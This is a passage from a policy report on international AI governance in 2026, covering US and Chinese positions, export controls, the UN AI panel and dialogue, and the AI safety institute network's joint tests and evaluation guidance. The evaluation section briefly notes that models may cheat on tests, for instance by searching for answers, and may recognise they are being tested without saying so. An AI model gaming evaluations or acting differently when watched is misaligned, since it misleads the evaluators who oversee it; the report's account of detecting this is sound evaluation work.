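The administration has built its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals. The State Department coordinates the coalition, which began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. The ten newcomers were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates.

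American officials say they want to work with "like-minded" nations. Kazakhstan's membership suggests that the phrase refers more to supply chains than to democracy.

Members can expect practical benefits. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) mentions a "Pax Pass" that speeds related shipments through the Panama Canal, and a manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines. In July 2026 the State Department also invited bids for a system that would certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed their passage through customs. Tanner and colleagues report that the department expected to sign three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, and to begin with a pilot in Panama.

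Pax Silica does not test models or investigate accidents, but it could produce reliable records of where advanced chips went. A safety body's inspectors would need such records to check a limit on computing power. Washington is funding these records for commercial and security reasons and has not committed to sharing them.

Washington offers American products to countries outside the coalition's core. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged governments to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). This lets a country run its own systems but gives it no say over the supplier. In 2026 the administration abruptly ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. Executives quoted in a Politico report cited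 by Zweifel-Keegan feared the episode would undercut the sales pitch.

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was highly sceptical of supranational bodies "in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He added that the administration had not decided how to proceed. A narrow system for sharing incident reports would fit his remarks if it could not issue orders.

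Washington also accepts coercive international rules when it writes and enforces them. The White House plan proposes tariffs and other pressure to bring allies into line with American export controls. The administration prefers "plurilateral" controls, which a chosen group of states adopts together, to relying solely on treaty bodies. The plan also calls for more checks abroad on how buyers use American chips, especially in countries without a resident American export control officer. These checks are a form of inspection, which suggests that the administration's difficulty is specifically with foreigners inspecting the United States.

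Trump gave his reason in September 2026, after talks with China's president, Xi Jinping. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said of American AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and argued that the country in the lead should not share. He may overestimate the lead, but his belief in it still affects his decision. He would see less to lose from inspections if the lead shrank, or if inspectors could check a limit without learning how a model worked.

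He also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". That is an objection to limiting development, and it would apply in any forum.

In November Trump sounded more open to rules. He told the television programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was willing to work on them with Democrats (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Six weeks earlier he had said "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But on 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (ABP Live, *APEC Summit*). He also warned there that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

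The two November statements are consistent if he meant American guardrails in one and international regulation in the other. American guardrails would not directly help a central body, but they might help it indirectly, because a law requiring American developers to be tested at home would produce results that Washington could choose to share.

Trump's condition for guardrails was that they must not drop America into "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had put no comparable limits on its own industry. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, said in the Chinese-language *Global Times* article *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China already had a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for humanlike AI and for agents. If she is right, Trump's condition is easier to meet than he thinks. But rules about humanlike chatbots do not limit the training of frontier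 models, and an American president would want evidence that Chinese rules restrain China's leading developers.

### What China asks for

China's basic text is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Under its principles, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. The Initiative opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. On safety, it favours human control of AI and a system of tests graded by risk. It also supports discussions within the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI, which is much further than the current American government will go.

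China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* lists respect for national sovereignty and equal treatment of states among the Chinese plan's principles. China wanted a consensus-based framework centred on the UN, with international coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency.

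China can support a body that acts by consensus, meaning only when no member objects, without fear of being outvoted. A strong UN role on these terms would constrain Beijing little, so Chinese enthusiasm for the UN is weak evidence that China would accept orders from it.

CSIS explains China's support less favorably, arguing that the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. That motive is plausible, but self-interest is a normal reason to join an institution and does not make Chinese commitments worthless. A better test of China's intentions would be whether it accepted an obligation that burdened its own developers.

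Chinese officials repeated their preference for the UN in 2026, but China will evidently use other forums too. At the launch of a government white paper in June, Zhou Haibing of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called the UN the main channel for global AI governance. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) also reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all parties to take part in the new organisation China was preparing. In September, after the US and China agreed to talk directly, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called that dialogue "an important pathway" and again asked for a central UN role.

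Guo set terms for the direct talks too: respect, fairness and reciprocity. These would rule out an arrangement in which only China made disclosures.

**Exclusive groups.** Zhou said that China firmly rejected closed and exclusive models of development and technological monopolies. In the same remarks, he praised AI cooperation through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Neither includes the United States. China evidently accepts some exclusive groups and objects mainly to those that withhold technology from it. It might therefore accept a small safety group that it could join on equal terms, even if the group left out most of the world.

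A group that required members to share democratic values would be much harder for China to accept. The requirement would exclude China by design, and China rejected ideological divisions in its 2023 text.

China puts development first. Zhou described training programmes to help developing countries overcome shortages of technology and skills. At home, the government has an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy. Chen and Gu (2026) write in a state-media article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, that more than 600 million people in China use generative AI. They also mention official guidance that calls for monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. China's programme thus includes safety work, but alongside continued development.

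This leaves little room for a deliberate slowdown. Trump claimed in September 2026 that China, like the United States, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He had an interest in saying so, and Chinese statements support only part of the claim. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026), an Associated Press report from Shenzhen, describes Xi and other Asian leaders as wanting regulation to protect financial stability and cybersecurity. But Xi's government has made faster adoption a national goal. Its equal right to develop AI would also be hard to reconcile with a limit that took effect while China was behind.

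The two governments would have opposite reasons to reject such a limit. The United States could lose its lead if others cheated, while China could be locked into second place. A limit that let China catch up first might appeal to Beijing, but Washington would find it even harder to accept.

**Open models.** In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Zweifel-Keegan connects the speech to China's promotion of open models, which poorer countries can download and run themselves. He says the policy is also practical, because China lacks the computing power to serve everyone from its own data centres and open release shifts the cost of running the models to users. He doubts that these users would be fully independent, since Chinese models may tie them to Chinese technical standards and hardware.

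The United States has a similar policy. The White House's web page on its 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists encouraging open-source and open-weight AI among the plan's aims. A central body that restricted open release would therefore face resistance from both powers. If an open model turned out to be dangerous, the body could not recall the copies.

### Export controls as a barrier

American export controls require a licence to sell certain advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends these controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The White House plan justifies the controls by citing the military and economic value of AI computing power, and proposes new controls on the component systems of chip-making machines.

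Washington has varied how strictly it applies the controls. In 2025 Trump banned chip sales to China, then pledged in July to let the American firms Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips there. In the week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, his administration tightened the rules on using chips remotely. Experts told the Associated Press that this closed a major loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. At the time of the summit, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

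A forum would have trouble taking any position on these controls. If it endorsed them, China would be approving measures against itself, and if it condemned them, the United States would be giving up one of its main tools. Negotiators could easily leave the subject out of the work of a body that publishes scientific reports. That is harder for a body that monitors computing power, because the information it collects is also useful for enforcing the controls.

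The American plan proposes location checks, which would use features on advanced chips to confirm that the chips are not in "countries of concern". An international inspectorate could use similar features to count the chips at a declared data centre. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that the count would reach American export enforcers, particularly if it revealed chips that had entered China illegally. Inspectors might have to promise that declarations would not lead to penalties, and Washington might see this as a pardon for smugglers.

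Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which Chen and Gu present as a way for China to keep the initiative. Each domestic chip that replaces an American one reduces Washington's leverage and removes a sale that American companies could have recorded. For now, the effect on total computing power is limited because Huawei's output is still much smaller than Nvidia's.

If Washington believes that export controls on chips can hold China back, it has less need for an agreement that limits both sides. That calculation would change if the controls failed, or if Chinese developers reached the frontier despite them.

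US export controls have not prevented contact. On 19 November, days after Washington tightened the rules on remote use, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to verify compliance. Export controls seem to hinder cooperation more as it becomes more intrusive. The two leaders can agree on a principle while one restricts the other's access to chips, but exchanging chip inventories would require much more trust.

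### Would Beijing accept inspectors?

China's 2023 and 2025 texts neither offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres nor expressly refuse it. Support for testing and transparency could mean anything from agreeing on a set of test questions to letting outsiders study a model's internal workings. Chen and Gu describe a Chinese evaluation that put 313 high-risk scientific questions to 38 models from China and abroad. Researchers can often run such tests with ordinary access to a model, so the tests don't show whether China would let inspectors into the buildings where developers train new models.

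China's emphasis on sovereignty makes it less likely to accept intrusive inspection but does not rule it out, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to a treaty. Both China and the United States belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants, so neither rejects foreign inspection in every field. But this comparison makes AI inspection look easier to agree on than it is, because members of that convention had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas both powers want more advanced AI.

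Reciprocity is probably the more immediate condition. China would expect inspectors to visit American sites on the same terms as Chinese ones, and Trump has said he does not want to open American AI to China. Beijing can therefore appear flexible without having to prove it. A public Chinese offer to admit inspectors to one working data centre, if Washington did the same, would be far better evidence of flexibility than another statement in favour of transparency.

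### Conditions that changed and conditions that lasted

The biggest changes in US policy after January 2025 concerned the UN, broad multilateral agreements and compulsory reporting by domestic developers. A later president could reverse these changes fairly quickly. Controls on chip exports to China, the preference for working with chosen partners and the wish to stay ahead of China all survived the change of government. The Biden administration also did not offer to put American frontier developers under international inspection. A new president might therefore return to a UN science panel long before accepting foreign inspectors.

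China's main conditions have stayed much the same since 2023: equal rights to develop AI, respect for sovereignty, a central UN role and no technological blockade. Beijing has since added its own organisation and the direct talks with Washington. But Xi has been in charge throughout, so this consistency does not show that a different leadership would keep the same conditions.

The table gives both governments' positions in early December 2026. "Silent" means at least one of them has not publicly stated a clear condition.

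| Condition | United States | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Partners of its choice, plus direct talks with China | Open to all states; no exclusive groups or ideological tests | Conflict over a broad body; overlap on direct talks |
| Mandate | Growth, secure supply chains and specific harms such as cyberattacks; no brakes on development | Development, help for poorer countries, risk testing and incident response; little sign of support for a slowdown | Overlap on incidents and some security risks; conflict over a broad governing role |
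| Host | Not the UN as manager of AI | The UN as main channel, alongside a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai | Conflict over the UN; silent on a neutral host outside it |
| Legal force | Voluntary commitments, except for export controls that it enforces itself | Consensus among sovereign states | Overlap on weak obligations; silent on which binding duties China would accept |
| Inspection | Checks on exported chips abroad; unwilling to open its own AI to China | No public offer or express refusal; wants reciprocity in direct talks | Conflict over reciprocal access; silent on what China would allow |
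| Export controls | Keeps them and wants allies to copy them | Rejects them as unilateral coercion | Conflict |

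## The UN panel and dialogue: China takes part, the United States objects

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted the American resolution in March and the Chinese one on 1 July, both without a vote. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* counts China among the American resolution's 123 co-sponsors. China must have joined late, because the first draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, does not list it as a sponsor. More than 140 countries sponsored the Chinese resolution, and Razdan, in the *South China Morning Post*, names the United States as one of them.

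The American resolution called on countries to protect personal data and human rights and to watch AI for risks. The Chinese one urged rich countries to share knowledge and transfer technology to poorer ones. It also reaffirmed the American resolution, as the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* shows. Neither text was binding or covered military uses.

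China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, but on the same day he attacked a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The new resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Fu said American actions did not foster. The United States had therefore endorsed wording that China could quote against American policy. But the resolution committed neither side to anything, which is partly why agreement was easy in 2024.

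### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue also began in 2024, when a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel, like those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue to draw on its work. According to CSIS, member states committed to both that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiation over the details, which ended with resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

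The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members with three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

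The Panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and may add shorter thematic briefs. It synthesises and analyses existing research, but has no authority to test models, demand documents or visit data centres. Military AI is outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside another UN event. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. Its two co-chairs write a summary, which no government has to endorse. Existing UN offices must support both the Dialogue and the panel without new money, but states, companies and foundations may donate. The UN must disclose these donations.

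*UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, traces how the drafts became less ambitious. The June 2025 draft anticipated an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. In July the negotiators replaced this with a declaration that governments would negotiate. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the talks, put that draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text goes forward unless a state objects by a deadline. Under the final version, which was weaker again, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are only to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. CADE does not identify the states that wanted the weaker wording, so the change is not evidence of specifically American pressure.

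The United States let the resolution pass without a vote on 26 August 2025. It could have forced one, as it did the same day on a text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, where it lost 114 to 1. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, mentions no American statement on the AI text, though such summaries can leave things out. Washington did not think the two bodies were worth a vote that summer, but a government that allows a consensus does not necessarily endorse the result.

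### The vote of February 2026

The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the list of 40 names came before the Assembly. The US delegate asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted against it with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to AP (2026).

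Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American objection also covered the Dialogue. The United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Lovelace also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the Panel's members had not been selected transparently.

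The UN could address the last complaint by publishing more about how it chose the panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The other complaints are much harder to meet, because Washington could always accuse a body that included China of being under authoritarian influence, and any UN body of exceeding the UN's competence.

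The US charge of regulation makes more sense as a worry about what could come later, because the panel itself is not allowed to prescribe policy. The 2025 drafts pointed towards a negotiated resolution on AI governance, and a future General Assembly could return to that idea by majority vote.

China voted for the Panel and asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue". Capacity-building means helping countries, mainly poorer ones, acquire the skills, computing power and data they need to use AI. China also wanted the Panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Supporting the Panel required little of China, since the Panel's mandate does not oblige Chinese developers to hand anything over.

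Two Americans and two Chinese experts sit on the Panel, the maximum for each country. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics professor from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. All four serve in a personal capacity, so the Americans kept their seats despite their government's objection, and their presence does not mean the United States accepts the Panel.

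Personal capacity is a legal status and does not guarantee that a member is free from pressure at home. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. It said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and that these links raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They described the work to the Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.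 The Panel met in person in Madrid in April and then held two or three online meetings in most weeks.

In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them disagreed so strongly with a conclusion that it might hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would approve or reject the finished text and the report would record any rejection at the end. Nobody rejected it. Under this rule neither the American nor the Chinese members could have blocked a finding that the majority supported. Resolution 79/325 also doesn't give governments a right to approve the text before publication.

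But members still looked for consensus, which probably made the report more cautious. Ressa told governments to read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Findings that divided the members needed the most evidence and negotiation.

The Panel made no policy recommendations. Bengio said that recommendations would quickly politicise it, and that it was the Dialogue's job to weigh the evidence against each country's values. Some governments wanted recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations" and what the Panel would propose on technology transfer and access to infrastructure. India belongs to the same bloc but urged the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate, and wanted the benefits of AI to get as much attention as the risks.

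The report avoided recommendations but was still not neutral by Washington's standards. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying at the launch that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Less than a year earlier, Kratsios, the White House science director, had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation.

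Bengio described the July document as preliminary and said the first full annual report would follow in 2027.

### The Geneva session

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's agenda was therefore close to what governments in general had asked for.

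White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke for the United States, emphasising adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. By sending her, the United States took part in a body whose legitimacy it had denied five months earlier. This fits the White House plan's approach of arguing against regulation from inside such bodies.

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke for China in the discussion of AI divides. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for a focus on capacity-building. He also said that countries have a right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. That could be read as a criticism of American efforts to sign up partners for American technology, and it suits China's interest in supplying its own models. Jia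 then invited everyone to the World AI Conference China was about to host in Shanghai.

Jia held a higher rank than Strickland, but neither speech contained a commitment that other states could check. Both governments attended the forum, which is the weakest form of acceptance, but only China endorses it as the right place for the work.

张 (2026) wrote for Xinhua, in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, that the Dialogue had called for a global system of AI governance. Guterres did call for a global mechanism in his opening speech, but the Dialogue has no procedure for adopting such a call on behalf of its 193 members.

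Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy specialists held two weeks later, whose participants spoke anonymously. Several were fairly positive, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. They also pointed out that the Panel has a three-year mandate, while only one more session of the Dialogue is assured, in New York in May 2027.

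The Dialogue is nominally annual, but the resolution fixes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Dialogue therefore has one meeting left to prove useful to governments, after which it will have had at most four days of formal discussion in total.

### Doubts about independence

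The Panel can influence governments only if they trust it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and lose authority if they fail to balance the two. The Panel also has to be independent of industry, because companies fund much of the research in the field.

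At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest when many members had ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members disclosed their interests continuously and worked under confidentiality arrangements, and that the Panel strictly limited access to its meetings and documents. She said that governments and companies were bound to take an interest, but that this was different from interference.

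The criticism continued after her answer. A week after the report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in the title of a *Tech Policy Press* article that the report "does not establish its independence". In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses.

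A conflict of interest is a reason to check a person's work, but it does not prove the work is biased. Since all 40 members had a chance to reject the report, one member with a conflict would have needed to persuade or mislead many others. That protection is weaker if several members have similar ties.

The rules could also be stricter. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed, but it does not bar people with conflicts. It requires donations to the Panel to be made public, but not members' declarations. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders judge any conflicts. In February, the United Kingdom similarly urged the Panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and managing disagreements.

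Better disclosure would improve the Panel's standing with European governments and researchers, but it probably wouldn't win over the United States, which objected mainly to the UN having any role in AI governance.

### What a majority can do without Washington

The United States hardly faces the usual choice between joining a body and staying out, because the Panel and the Dialogue belong to the General Assembly, of which it is a member. It can vote against both bodies and still attend the meetings and read the reports. A majority of the Assembly could also extend both mandates in 2027 even if the United States objected again.

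The Assembly has less power to fund bodies than to create them. Member states must contribute to the UN's general costs, and a state that owes at least two full years of contributions can lose its vote. But the Panel has no new share of that budget, and the Assembly cannot make anyone donate. In his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. Other countries can fairly easily make up for missing American donations. Spain, for example, offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. If companies or AI-funded foundations filled the gap instead, the doubts about independence would grow.

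Data and access are harder to replace. An Assembly vote cannot make the US government share what its officials learn from testing unreleased models, or make an American or Chinese company open its systems to outsiders. A majority can therefore accomplish more on some of the four jobs of a central body than on others.

The Panel can assess the science without American consent and has started to do so. Its main weakness is the evidence available to it. Bengio told the Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years to be published, while companies release new systems without waiting for them. The briefs planned before the next annual report should help a little, but the subjects named so far are the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, none of which is mainly about the dangerous abilities of frontier models. American support could give the Panel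 government test results, though more openness from companies would probably help more.

Neither body can set standards or run tests. The Panel may only analyse existing research, and the Dialogue can discuss whether national approaches are compatible but cannot adopt a common one. China does want the UN to go further on cybersecurity. In July it submitted a position paper calling for a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*. It sent the paper to a separate UN body on information technology security, so even China does not rely on the Dialogue for this. Cyberattacks are also among the few subjects on which American officials see some value in coordination. Both governments might therefore accept a cybersecurity test, but the United States would probably want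 a different host.

For incident reporting, the Dialogue offers only a place to share "best practices and lessons learned", where a government could choose to describe an accident. The Assembly could create a voluntary register by majority vote, but the most valuable reports would come from the United States and China, which have the leading developers. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from the UN's voluntary register of arms transfers, which suggests that it would not report AI incidents to a similar one. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

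Neither body can verify compliance, whatever the two powers think of them, because they have no inspectors and no agreed limits to check. A mandate restricted to civilian AI would also complicate inspections of data centres that serve armed forces as well. States would need to negotiate a separate verification agreement, and each would have to consent to it. China's vote for the Panel does not show whether it would sign one, because the Panel did not require China to open any facilities to inspection.

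## The network of AI safety institutes: the United States is a member, China is not

The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regularly test AI models, unlike the UN bodies. The United States belongs to the network and China does not. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* listed ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

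The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, while Joe Biden was president. The host was the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. President Trump's administration later renamed the office but still takes credit for the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the office, under its new name, with founding the network.

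### Joint tests

In a joint test, several institutes run the same tasks on the same models and compare results. If the scores differ, the institutes can look for the difference in method that caused the discrepancy.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A year later the members agreed that evaluators should consider several languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

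The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise was mainly meant to teach the members how to test agents, so it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

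All ten members except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. The participant lists in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* and on the Australian page give no reason for its absence. The second exercise came within weeks of Trump's return to office, when the American institute's future was uncertain. That may explain why the United States missed it, but hardly explains why it missed the third, in July. The United States has therefore been less involved in practice than its membership suggests.

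### The best-practice document of July 2026

The United States has contributed more to the network's written guidance. *Best Practice* (2026) is the first full guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers automated evaluations of language models, in which a program, often another language model, marks the answers. It is written for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments.

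The evaluator first decides why it is testing and what it wants to measure. "Scientific ability" is too vague, but a test can measure the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then looks for an existing benchmark (a standard set of questions) and checks that the questions measure that ability, are hard enough and have not leaked into training data.

Much of the advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail because a prompt is badly worded, so evaluators try different prompts and settings. They should not do this with the final test questions, because they would be fitting the method to those questions. The document suggests three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final measurement.

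Holding back part of a small benchmark for the final score makes that score imprecise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% range is about 36% to 64%. A second institute that drew a different 50 questions could easily get 60% for the same model without either institute having made a mistake. Halving the range takes four times as many questions. The document therefore recommends that evaluators report their uncertainty, and says that the number of questions in each set usually matters more than the percentage split.

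Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the model version and the company serving it, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. They should read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and for signs that the model recognises it is being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often that happens.

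The document leaves out many of the tests that matter most for frontier safety, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes agents, although many of its practices apply to them. It gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results. The members chose to start with the evaluations that new testers are likely to run first, and UK AISI says further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

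The guidance draws mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on benchmark evaluations, and cites it on almost every page. It also cites a joint British and American paper on analysing logs. The United States thus gets other governments to adopt methods close to its own. The network suits Washington partly because the guidance places no duties on American developers.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

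In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He still kept national security central to the work, telling CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

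The office stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary dealings with developers. The biggest change was to its stated purpose. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. Abroad, it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of AI standards. This mandate would require the American member to oppose any attempt to turn the network into a regulator.

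In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to the agreements the institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The June 2026 executive order on early government access then gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this access would be used in CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

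In late June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. The order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but changes no statute, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The center's duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of 2025 almost word for word.

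The office has had more serious problems than its name. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that it had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could now influence the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring money and attention.

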